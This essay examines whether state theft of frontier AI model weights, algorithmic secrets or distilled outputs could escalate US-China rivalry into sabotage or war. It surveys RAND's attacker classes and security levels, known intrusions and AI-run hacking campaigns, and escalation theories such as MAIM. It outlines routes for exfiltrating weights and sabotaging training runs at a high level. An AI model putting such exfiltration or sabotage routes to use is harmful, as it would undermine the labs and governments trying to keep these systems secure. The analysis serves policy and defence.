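# Will state theft of AI models lead to conflict between the United States and China?

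## What can be stolen from an AI lab and how well it is guarded

A few companies, usually called frontier labs, build the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of what a lab owns would fit on a few hard drives. The finished model is a set of files, and the know-how behind it is in code, documents and the memories of the lab's engineers. Foreign governments have an interest in obtaining both, and American security experts worry most about China.

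Whether thefts of this kind will lead to conflict between the United States and China depends partly on what counts as conflict. The mildest responses are protesting, expelling a diplomat or indicting a hacker. Sanctions and export bans are more severe, followed by sabotage, such as a cyberattack that disables a rival's data centre, and then armed force. Escalation means a state's move from one kind of response to a more severe one. Governments protest about spying all the time, so the claim that AI theft leads to conflict is close to trivial if the mildest responses count, but the claim that it leads to armed force is alarming and needs much stronger evidence.

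How far a theft might push a government up that scale depends partly on what the thief gains and how hard the theft is to prevent.

### Weights, secrets and copied outputs

People use "AI theft" for three different acts: copying a model's weights, taking a lab's unpublished methods, and training a rival model on a lab's outputs.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and four colleagues, published by the US research institute RAND, explains why the file is such an attractive target. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A thief pays only the running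 costs. The thief also needs the architecture, the layout of the network that the numbers fit into, but RAND considers this harder to protect than the weights and thinks an attacker might infer it from the file. The lab's monitoring and usage limits do not apply to a stolen copy, so the thief can use the model for any purpose.

Stealing the file does not give the thief the ability to build the next model either, because the training data, training code and experienced staff stay at the lab. The thief can train the stolen copy further, but otherwise it does not improve, while the lab keeps developing better models.

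Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models. RAND points out that an architecture contains far less information than a set of weights, that many more employees need to know it, and that an engineer can memorize it and take it out of the building. The same is true of many training methods. US prosecutors brought a well-known case of this type against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. A stolen method is useless without chips, data and months of training, so the gain comes slowly. But it may last longer, because a better method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

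In a follow-up study, RAND extended its work on weights to what it calls algorithmic insights. It identified 44 ways to obtain these insights and defined five security levels for protecting them. RAND concluded that insights are harder to protect than weights because so many people and systems hold parts of them. But it judged the problem manageable, and thought many labs might already be taking the steps the lower levels require.

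Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs routinely do this with their own models, but the dispute is over outsiders who do it without permission. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes Anthropic, which defines a distillation attack as the "unauthorized, systematic extraction of a model's output transcripts" to train a separate model, by someone who gets around controls such as regional access limits. The distiller never accesses the weights but ends up with a model that imitates some of the original's abilities.

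According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's 186-page document, Anthropic counts an attempt to copy its model by training on transcripts as successful only if it meets two conditions. It must collect roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produce a real improvement in areas such as coding, hacking or biology. To make such copies less capable, Anthropic shows summaries in place of most of the model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase the remarks that the main model makes between steps of a task. Test models that the company trained on the altered transcripts gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defence as "not yet highly robust".

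A distiller can copy only what a lab lets customers use. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it keeps a model for internal use, known only as Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than the best model it offers outsiders. Outsiders cannot distil such a model, so a foreign intelligence service that wants it has to steal the weights. Anthropic concludes from similar reasoning that weight theft becomes more attractive by comparison as it gets better at blocking distillation and vetting customers.

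These differences affect the risk of conflict. Distillation happens through accounts that the lab itself opened, so it looks more like a breach of contract than a break-in. The loss of a secret method may be discovered only years later, if at all. Weight theft gives the thief a working capability at once, perhaps one with military uses, so a government has the strongest reason to react sharply to it.

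### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and listed 38 ways an attacker could reach a model's weights. Fifteen are conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing or guessing credentials, breaking the access-control system, or bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy that is less protected. Five are specific to AI, including distillation. Three exploit suppliers, three involve eavesdropping or reaching isolated networks, and five rely on people, through bribery, extortion or a spy who applies for a job. The remaining seven involve physical access, and include an armed break-in and a military takeover, in which the theft would itself be a use of force.

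Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. The methods work independently of one another, so heavy spending on software security doesn't protect a lab against a bribed employee.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. Each security level includes the protections of the levels below it.

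| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it demands of a lab |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs and untargeted attacks | Standard commercial products, multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making moderate-effort or opportunistic attempts | Industry best practice everywhere, weights on servers only, outside reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled insiders | Few people with access, interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of defence |
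| SL4 | OC4: routine operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests for staff, four layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A fully isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight layers |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most here because defence against states begins at SL4. A lab at SL3 can still rely on well-configured software, but at SL4 it has to assume that the attacker has a stock of flaws nobody else has discovered, so RAND wants the critical protections built into hardware. One is confidential computing, which shields data even while a chip is working on it. Another is a cap on how fast data can leave the system, which helps because frontier models take up terabytes. Copying a two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours over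 a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If hardware limits the connection to ten megabits per second, copying takes more than eighteen days, which gives an alert security team a fair chance of noticing.

At SL5, a lab keeps the weights on a network with no link to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. RAND said in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". Labs would probably need help from the national security agencies, and some of the work would take years. RAND also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

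The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed about states. Some thought SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND scored the feasibility of theft from an average technology company with SL1 protections, so its scores make theft look easier than it would be at a better-protected lab.

The scores may understate the danger, because they describe a single operation and states can keep trying. An attack that works one time in twenty has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. RAND's OC4 covers operations that the leading states can mount more than a hundred times a year. RAND cites press reports of 231 cyber operations by US agencies in 2011, and a remark by a former FBI director implying that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. Officials told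 RAND's researchers that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, so counting publicly known cases also understates the threat.

Attackers' methods have also changed since 2024. In November 2025, Anthropic first documented a method of running largely autonomous attacks with AI, in a suspected state-sponsored campaign. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026*, it reports having since seen the method among every class of attacker it investigated, down to lone individuals. RAND based its classes on the assumption that skill and manpower are scarce, and AI is making both easier to obtain.

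### Where the labs stand

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 that security reviews place both companies at or just below SL3. Two people familiar with the matter gave the newspaper the ratings. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that neither is fully at SL3 and that both are well below the security a lab needs against China. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

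Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair as far as precision goes, since an outside assessor can miss both undisclosed controls and security holes. But Anthropic's own documents support its critics on the larger question of whether the lab could stop a determined state. In its August risk report, the company places sophisticated insiders, and states that use chains of previously unknown flaws, outside the scope of its present protections. It adds that no frontier developer, itself included, has security strong enough to meet that standard.

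The exclusion dates back to at least May 2025, when Anthropic introduced these protections under the name ASL-3 (its own scale, separate from RAND's) and described them as a defence of the weights against non-state attackers. The same month, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state from the standard, which had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". RAND's SL3 is meant to cover insider threats, so this gap alone might explain a rating just below SL3.

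People also disagree about who counts as an insider. *Anthropic Is Probably Not Meeting Its RSP Security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's security standard should cover potential theft by employees of cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, and that the exception for highly sophisticated attackers does not let Anthropic ignore these employees.

The August report lists ten controls on the weights, including requiring two people to approve access, allowing only approved programs to run, and capping the flow of outgoing data. These are similar to RAND's SL3 and SL4 measures. Outsiders cannot tell how well they work, because Anthropic has redacted caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six. The company expects the weights to become harder to protect, because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies and thinks attackers' abilities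 are growing faster than its defences. Mowshowitz welcomes the report's candour but considers it unacceptable to leave state attackers out of scope while the company holds a model as strong as Model 2.

### What thieves are known to have taken

The public record up to early December 2026 contains no confirmed case of a state copying a frontier lab's weights. RAND counts one leading model, or perhaps two, whose weights leaked permanently. It cites the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, neither of which is known to have been espionage.

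Intruders have broken into AI labs several times without reaching the model weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The stolen information included algorithmic secrets, or at least material close to them. In 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the industry's security at roughly SL3.

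The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key that let them use Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes. The contractors could query the model but did not obtain its weights.

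None of these intruders had resources close to those of a major intelligence service. Their successes show that both companies have had holes in their outer defences, but reveal little about the inner ones, because no intruder is known to have reached the weights. The lack of a confirmed state theft is also weak evidence that none has happened, since a competent service would try to leave no trace. A lab that did detect a theft would still have to establish who carried it out, and whether a government ordered it, tolerated it or merely knew of it.

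### Who should close the gap

So far the labs have mostly decided for themselves how much security to have. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the independent evaluator METR, found provisions on securing model weights in 11 companies' voluntary frameworks. But such provisions can be modest, and companies can rewrite them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could stand in for scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. The company does not promise to reach that level alone. It cites a collective action problem, in which careful developers slow down to install strong protections, others press on, and the least protected developers determine the pace of AI development. Regardless of what others do, Anthropic commits to continuing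 its ASL-3 protections and to pursuing ambitious research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the labs could do much more and that the government should require it. Anthropic's argument supports her case, since a rule that binds every lab removes the disadvantage of moving first. Anthropic (2026) has itself proposed legally requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks and issue risk reports at least every six months, which would make security gaps public but would not close them.

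The main objection to stricter duties is that they would burden labs, above all by slowing research. RAND's experts disagreed most over the measures that would slow researchers down. Some insisted that a lab can secure its weights only if it limits access to a few dozen people at most, while others called such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than SL3.

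A country that wants to stay ahead can roughly compare the benefit of security with the delay it causes by measuring both in months. Suppose a lab leads its foreign rival by six months and a theft would erase the whole lead. Security that lowers the chance of theft by 30 percentage points then saves 1.8 months on average, so it is worth any delay shorter than that. In practice, theft would probably erase only part of the lead, since the weights come without the methods, and nobody knows the true probabilities. But the lab bears the delay, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on others, so a company that considers only its own interests will tend to invest too little in security. This is the usual economic case for regulation.

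Regulation cannot give a private firm everything SL5 requires, such as a counter-intelligence service or access to classified warnings. RAND thinks SL5 needs government help, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others, goes further and wants the state to take charge of the labs' security. Anthropic has suggested a lighter arrangement, in which third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. It thinks auditors and standards bodies might do this in the shorter run through voluntary schemes. A company could leave such a scheme if it asked for more security than the company wanted to pay for.

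## The argument that theft will bring states into conflict

Some people who want the government to guard AI labs think a serious theft could push the United States and China into sabotage or even armed force. Their argument has four steps: a state steals an important model or method, the theft shifts power between the two countries, the victim finds out, and then one of the two governments acts.

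The whole chain is less likely to hold than any single link. If, to take an illustrative figure, each link had a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have a 24 percent chance. But theft could also lead to conflict without every link. A thief that has grown stronger may become more aggressive even if the victim never discovers the theft, and a government may attack because it fears what a rival is about to steal or build.

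### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He expected companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people, within a few years, and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, soon afterwards. He thought that superintelligence would decide military competition between states, and that a country that stole it would gain in one operation what its rival had spent trillions of dollars to build.

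Aschenbrenner measured the value of algorithmic secrets in computing power. He estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, so he valued those secrets at 10 to 100 times more computing power, which corresponds to two to four years of progress. He guessed that US controls on chip exports raised the cost of computing for Chinese labs only about threefold, so a leak of one year's methods would cancel out the effect of the controls.

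The estimate depends heavily on the size of the lead, because stealing a secret doesn't help a rival that has already discovered it. If Chinese labs are only six months behind in their methods, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.8.

Aschenbrenner also drew on the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld his measurements showing that graphite might work in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly the next year, had no published result to check against, and chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the German bomb project, though historians disagree about how much it mattered.

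He was less worried about the theft of 2024 model weights, since a stolen GPT-4 would have done little for China without the methods behind it. His worst case was the theft of a model that could automate AI research, just before its owner used it to speed up progress dramatically. China could then run copies of the model as researchers, which would erase even a large American lead.

Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to two years would give the United States time to make superintelligence safe. It could, for instance, spend an extra six months working on ways to control the system or defend against new weapons. With a lead of one to two months, any pause could give China the advantage, so both countries would rush and skip precautions. He believed even a few months' head start on superintelligence might be militarily decisive. But in his chapter on security, he says much more about how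 theft would cause a race than about how the race would lead to war.

### Whether the breakthroughs leaked

Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and no public evidence shows that he was right. He may still have been right, since a lab can leak a method without noticing. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, so it does little to support the rest of his argument.

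*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures in which the performance gap between US and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Leaks could have caused this, but so could distillation or good independent research. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published a description of its method. A capable rival can apparently reproduce some breakthroughs quickly once it knows they are possible.

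Abiri uses the figures to argue that weaker regulation cannot produce a lasting lead, but they also count against the claim that theft shifts power. If leads vanish within months anyway, theft only helps the rival catch up sooner. Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that a few months will matter far more once AI does much of the research.

### How near the worst case is

The best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent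 of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The models are not yet the automated researchers of Aschenbrenner's worst case. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reported that AI was not yet able to produce major advances in the core work of training models entirely on its own, though researchers had noticed "signs of life" that hinted it might do so before long. A thief who copied Anthropic's best model in the autumn of 2026 would therefore have gained a powerful research assistant that still needed skilled people to direct it.

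Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must multiply researchers' labour for AI progress to double in speed. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as on methods. If compute grows no faster than before, she reasons, methods must improve two to three times faster for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so AI must multiply labour by four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

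All these figures are uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, and that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make the result harder to check, but they suggest that Anthropic considers its unpublished methods valuable to competitors, as Aschenbrenner's argument requires.

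Anthropic has its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, which either observed or expected progress can meet. Cotra thinks the company had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. So the worst case had not arrived by late 2026, but Anthropic, the company best placed to know, was preparing for something close to it. Faster progress also makes any given lead more valuable. If the pace has doubled, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a one-year lead did before.

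### Retaliation

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how a theft might lead to retaliation. Its events are imagined, so it illustrates how this could happen but is not evidence that it will.

In the February 2027 episode of *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 from OpenBrain, a fictional American lab. Agent-2 is only slightly worse at hacking than the best humans and can run as thousands of copies, so the US Defense Department considers it a critical advantage. OpenBrain detects an unusual transfer that is clearly a state operation. The president orders cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, the leading Chinese lab. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has moved 40 percent of its AI computing power into a heavily protected zone. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

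The episode escalates to sabotage and a show of force, but nobody fires a shot. Chinese spies had already been inside OpenBrain for years, probably stealing its methods, without provoking a similar response. The president retaliates only after China steals the weights of a model with obvious military uses. OpenBrain notices that theft immediately, and there is no doubt about who was responsible. A real government might have to decide whether to retaliate with much weaker evidence.

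The most direct objection is that retaliation cannot recover a copied file. In the story, the United States gains little from its attacks, and DeepCent keeps Agent-2. A president who foresaw this might prefer to protect the next model. The fictional White House also does this, by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. Retaliation could still deter the next theft, but only if it hurt China more than the stolen model helped it.

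The timing in *AI 2027* no longer looks far-fetched. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration METR found is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. This supports the scenario's forecast of research speed, but it isn't evidence about whether a president would retaliate.

### Misreading an intrusion

Two governments could also come into conflict without either wanting it. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan argued that states often break into each other's networks for defensive reasons, such as learning what a rival is planning. The victim cannot easily tell this from preparation for an attack, because both begin with the same kind of access. So it feels threatened and responds with intrusions of its own, which frighten the other side.

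An AI lab could easily mistake spying for sabotage, since a spy who can copy its files may also be able to alter them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists ways to sabotage an AI project, including poisoning its training data and corrupting its weights. It points out that the results of training runs are hard to predict even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect. The same uncertainty could make an innocent failure look like sabotage. A lab that found a Chinese intruder after a disappointing training run might suspect the intruder of ruining it, even if the intruder had only read documents.

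Misunderstandings about who controls the labs could make conflict more likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. Beijing might therefore mistake an American company's commercial project for a military one and spy on it more aggressively. Washington might then see the spying as an attack on a private firm.

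The main objection is that a victim usually has time to think. A government that detects a missile launch may have minutes to respond, whereas a lab that finds an intruder can shut off the access, which removes most of the immediate threat, and then examine its systems and retrain a damaged model if necessary. Misreading an intrusion is therefore more likely to lead to further hacking than to armed force, unless leaders believe that a delay of weeks could lose them the race. They would believe this in Aschenbrenner's scenario, where the lead is one to two months.

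### Preventive attack

The argument involves armed force mainly in the form of preventive attack, in which a state uses force or sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage later. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading states already threaten each other in this way. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that if one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether the state kept or lost control of its superintelligence.

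They describe a ladder of possible actions:

| Step, from mildest to most severe | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's messages, staff devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them |
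| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats against targets unrelated to AI |

The escalation ladder proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues puts the theft of weights on the same step as covert sabotage, above ordinary spying. A government that adopted this ladder might consider sabotage a proportionate response to theft. But MAIM is a theory of deterrence. If it works, the threat of sabotage prevents the bid for dominance and nobody has to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on the ladder in advance so that neither side misreads the other, and they think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

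Aschenbrenner wants a long American lead, protected by security strong enough to keep China out. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a lead would itself provoke an attack, and that trying to secure the labs against a superpower would drive away foreign researchers and increase the risk of escalation. A theft that narrowed the gap could make an attack less likely under their theory, because China would have less reason to fear American dominance, but under Aschenbrenner's it would begin the most dangerous part of the race.

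A preventive attack appears worthwhile to a state when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that a rival will gain dominance and use it, *q* is the chance that an attack would prevent this, *L* is the loss the state would otherwise suffer, and *C* is the loss from attacking. Leaders who think a rival's dominance would end their country's independence will judge *L* to be very large, so even a modest *p* may tempt them to attack. Patell and Guest warn that a government in this position might accept a risk of nuclear war.

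But *p* depends on three beliefs: that AI can make a country dominant, that the rival is on course to achieve this, and that it would use its dominance to threaten others' survival. If leaders thought each had a one in two chance of being true, given the ones before it, *p* would be only one in eight. Patell and Guest doubt that such dominance is possible, since a country would have to reduce the damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept. Nuclear retaliation also makes *C* enormous for anyone who bombs a nuclear power's data centres.

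They suggest that the United States could lower *p* further by showing restraint, for example by publicly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty. Such promises are hard to believe, because the temptation to break them grows with American power and a later president may have different aims. They can still help if Beijing starts out unsure, since the United States would only need to reassure it enough that waiting looks better than attacking.

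History gives the theory mixed support. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both built large nuclear arsenals. They also cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These cases make covert sabotage of an AI project plausible, but open strikes on China or the United States much less so. Patell and Guest cite both Hendrycks and colleagues, who consider preventive conflict highly likely, and Burdette and colleagues, who consider it unlikely.

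### Whether the argument creates the rivalry

Critics of Aschenbrenner argue that his framing helps create the rivalry he describes. They draw on securitization theory, which holds that an issue becomes a security matter when influential people present it as a threat to survival and their audience accepts this. Governments can then justify measures that would otherwise seem extreme. The political scientist Nathan Sears applied the theory to dangers facing all of humanity, including nuclear weapons and climate change. He found that efforts to address them tended to fail when the great powers put national survival ahead of the common danger.

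By this account, officials who are told that the United States must reach superintelligence before China are more likely to treat a theft as an attack on the nation and less likely to consider a joint limit on the technology. Abiri similarly criticizes the belief that countries must drop safety rules to win the race, arguing that when each country drops its rules for fear of the other, both become more vulnerable.

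Aschenbrenner's own account partly supports this criticism. He thought the labs still had time to improve their security because the Chinese government had not yet grasped how important AGI was, and so was not yet trying its hardest to steal it. A widely read American essay calling AGI the most powerful weapon ever built could help convince it. His defenders can answer that China was already stealing industrial secrets on a large scale, and that saying nothing would also have left the labs unguarded. The criticism is most relevant to how governments respond to a theft, which depends as much on what their leaders believe they have lost as on what the thief can do with it. It does not settle whether stolen AI would shift power.

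## The argument that states will treat it as ordinary spying

Governments have lost valuable secrets to foreign spies many times and have almost never used force in reply. If AI theft follows the same pattern, it will lead to arrests, sanctions and better security. This argument rests on past thefts, research into how states respond to hacking, international law, and doubts about how much a stolen model is worth.

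### Earlier thefts

The gravest known case is probably the theft of the atomic bomb's design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union detailed designs for the implosion bomb and some early information on the hydrogen bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Espionage*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly far sooner than Washington had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. British authorities arrested Fuchs in 1950, and the investigation led to several Americans, including Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953. President Truman's government reviewed its strategy towards the Soviet Union and sped up work on the hydrogen bomb, but did not attack.

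In 2015, hackers copied the background-check records of more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the US federal workforce. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. But he also admired the operation and said that American spies would not "hesitate for a minute" if they had the same opportunity, according to C4ISRNET's *OPM attack raises delicate political questions* (2015).

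The US government objected much more strongly when China stole trade secrets to help Chinese companies. In 2014, US prosecutors indicted Chinese military officers for economic espionage, and by August 2015 the Obama administration was reportedly preparing sanctions, writes Burke (2021) in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*. President Obama called such theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. But his administration held back the sanctions as Xi's visit approached, which frustrated a commentator in Lawfare's *Disconcerting U.S. Cyber Deterrence Troubles Continue*.

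At their summit that September, Obama and Xi pledged that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. They tacitly left spying for national security out of the pledge. Two months later, the G20 countries adopted almost the same wording.

The pledge held only in part. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since the agreement, but that China was by then well outside its terms. The South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* reported that Beijing rejected the accusation. *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) reported that the US Trade Representative had also accused China of breaking the pledge earlier that year, in a report that helped prepare the way for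 tariffs. Commercial theft therefore contributed to conflict, but the conflict took the form of trade penalties.

Burke suggests that the pledge may have declined because Xi never meant to keep it for long, or because he saw it as a personal promise to Obama that lapsed when Donald Trump took office. The two leaders also never defined where commercial advantage ends and national security begins. A frontier AI model is useful to both companies and armies, so Beijing could claim that stealing one was ordinary national-security spying, which the pledge allowed.

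One objection is that AI theft could be worse because none of these thefts gave the thief a lead that compounds. A stolen bomb design does little to speed up research on the next weapon, and personnel files go out of date. A model that could automate AI research, as in Aschenbrenner's worst case, would help the thief build the next model.

The atomic precedent is also less reassuring than it looks, because Fuchs was arrested after the Soviet test, too late to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. A lab that caught a theft within hours would leave its government more time to act before the thief could benefit. The precedent is still better evidence of restraint than a case in which nobody wanted to fight, because the United States held back when it had both the means to attack and a public argument for doing so. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the arguments for and against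 a preventive war on the Soviet Union, including the argument that American superiority in atomic weapons would never again be so great. Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, although leaders often advocated it only in veiled terms because striking first offended a powerful American ideal.

### Research on cyber escalation

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans react to a cyberattack as they would to an equally harmful attack by other means. They recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through an online labour market, as they explained on the politics site Good Authority. Each participant read about an attack on critical US infrastructure. The researchers varied the means of attack (hacking, air strikes or nuclear weapons) and how severe its consequences were, then asked what retaliation the participant would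 support.

When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent of survey participants were willing to retaliate with air strikes if the attackers had used hacking, 55 percent if they had used conventional weapons and 62 percent if they had used nuclear ones. Support for air strikes would presumably be lower after a theft, since copying a file kills nobody. But 42 percent is a large minority, and presidents don't decide by survey. Kreps and Schneider also cite war games in which American decision-makers were more likely to ignore cyberattacks than to respond with military force.

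Support for retaliation falls further when the culprit is less certain, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024). Researchers asked 2,025 people to choose between scenarios, such as one in which intelligence agencies were 70 percent sure that China was responsible and another in which they were 40 percent sure it was the United Kingdom.

Governments' past behaviour also supports this argument. The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset lists publicly known cyber operations between rival states. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, who help maintain it, analysed 272 operations from 2000 to 2016 in a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Only 89, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing a website. Espionage led to little escalation. When states did respond, they usually matched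 the severity of the original operation and rarely exceeded it.

A later version of the dataset covers 433 incidents up to 2020, of which 61 percent were espionage. Its compilers rated no incident above six on a severity scale of one to ten, where ten means mass death, according to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*.

The dataset leaves out thefts and retaliation that stayed secret, and the count of 89 excludes sanctions, indictments and other responses outside cyberspace. Most of the record also comes from relatively calm periods. Healey and Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that hacking can relieve pressure in such periods by giving leaders a non-lethal way to respond, but that the risks can change quickly when relations between states change. A theft discovered during a standoff over Taiwan could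 therefore have very different consequences from the same theft discovered in a quiet year.

AI may also make the older evidence less relevant. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an intrusion in July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents spent four days mapping 21 Taiwanese government systems. They broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli firm that analysed the attack could not determine which AI model the hackers had used. Faster attacks leave defenders less time to work out what is happening. Harder attribution could make retaliation less likely, since the Georgia Tech survey suggests that doubt restrains it, but a frightened government might blame the wrong state.

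Lee also found that officials and business people in Taiwan discussed the 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks without much alarm. Even a government under constant attack from its main adversary can come to see hacking as routine.

### The law on spying

A government that wanted to treat the theft of weights as an attack would have to say which international rule the thief had broken. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, the international lawyer Kurosaki (2026) argues that the United States would find this difficult.

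States disagree about when hacking violates another country's sovereignty. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access does. Most Western states require physical damage, a loss of function or interference with the work of government. Copying weights causes none of these, because the lab's system keeps working normally. The United Kingdom does not accept that a rule against violating sovereignty yet exists in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

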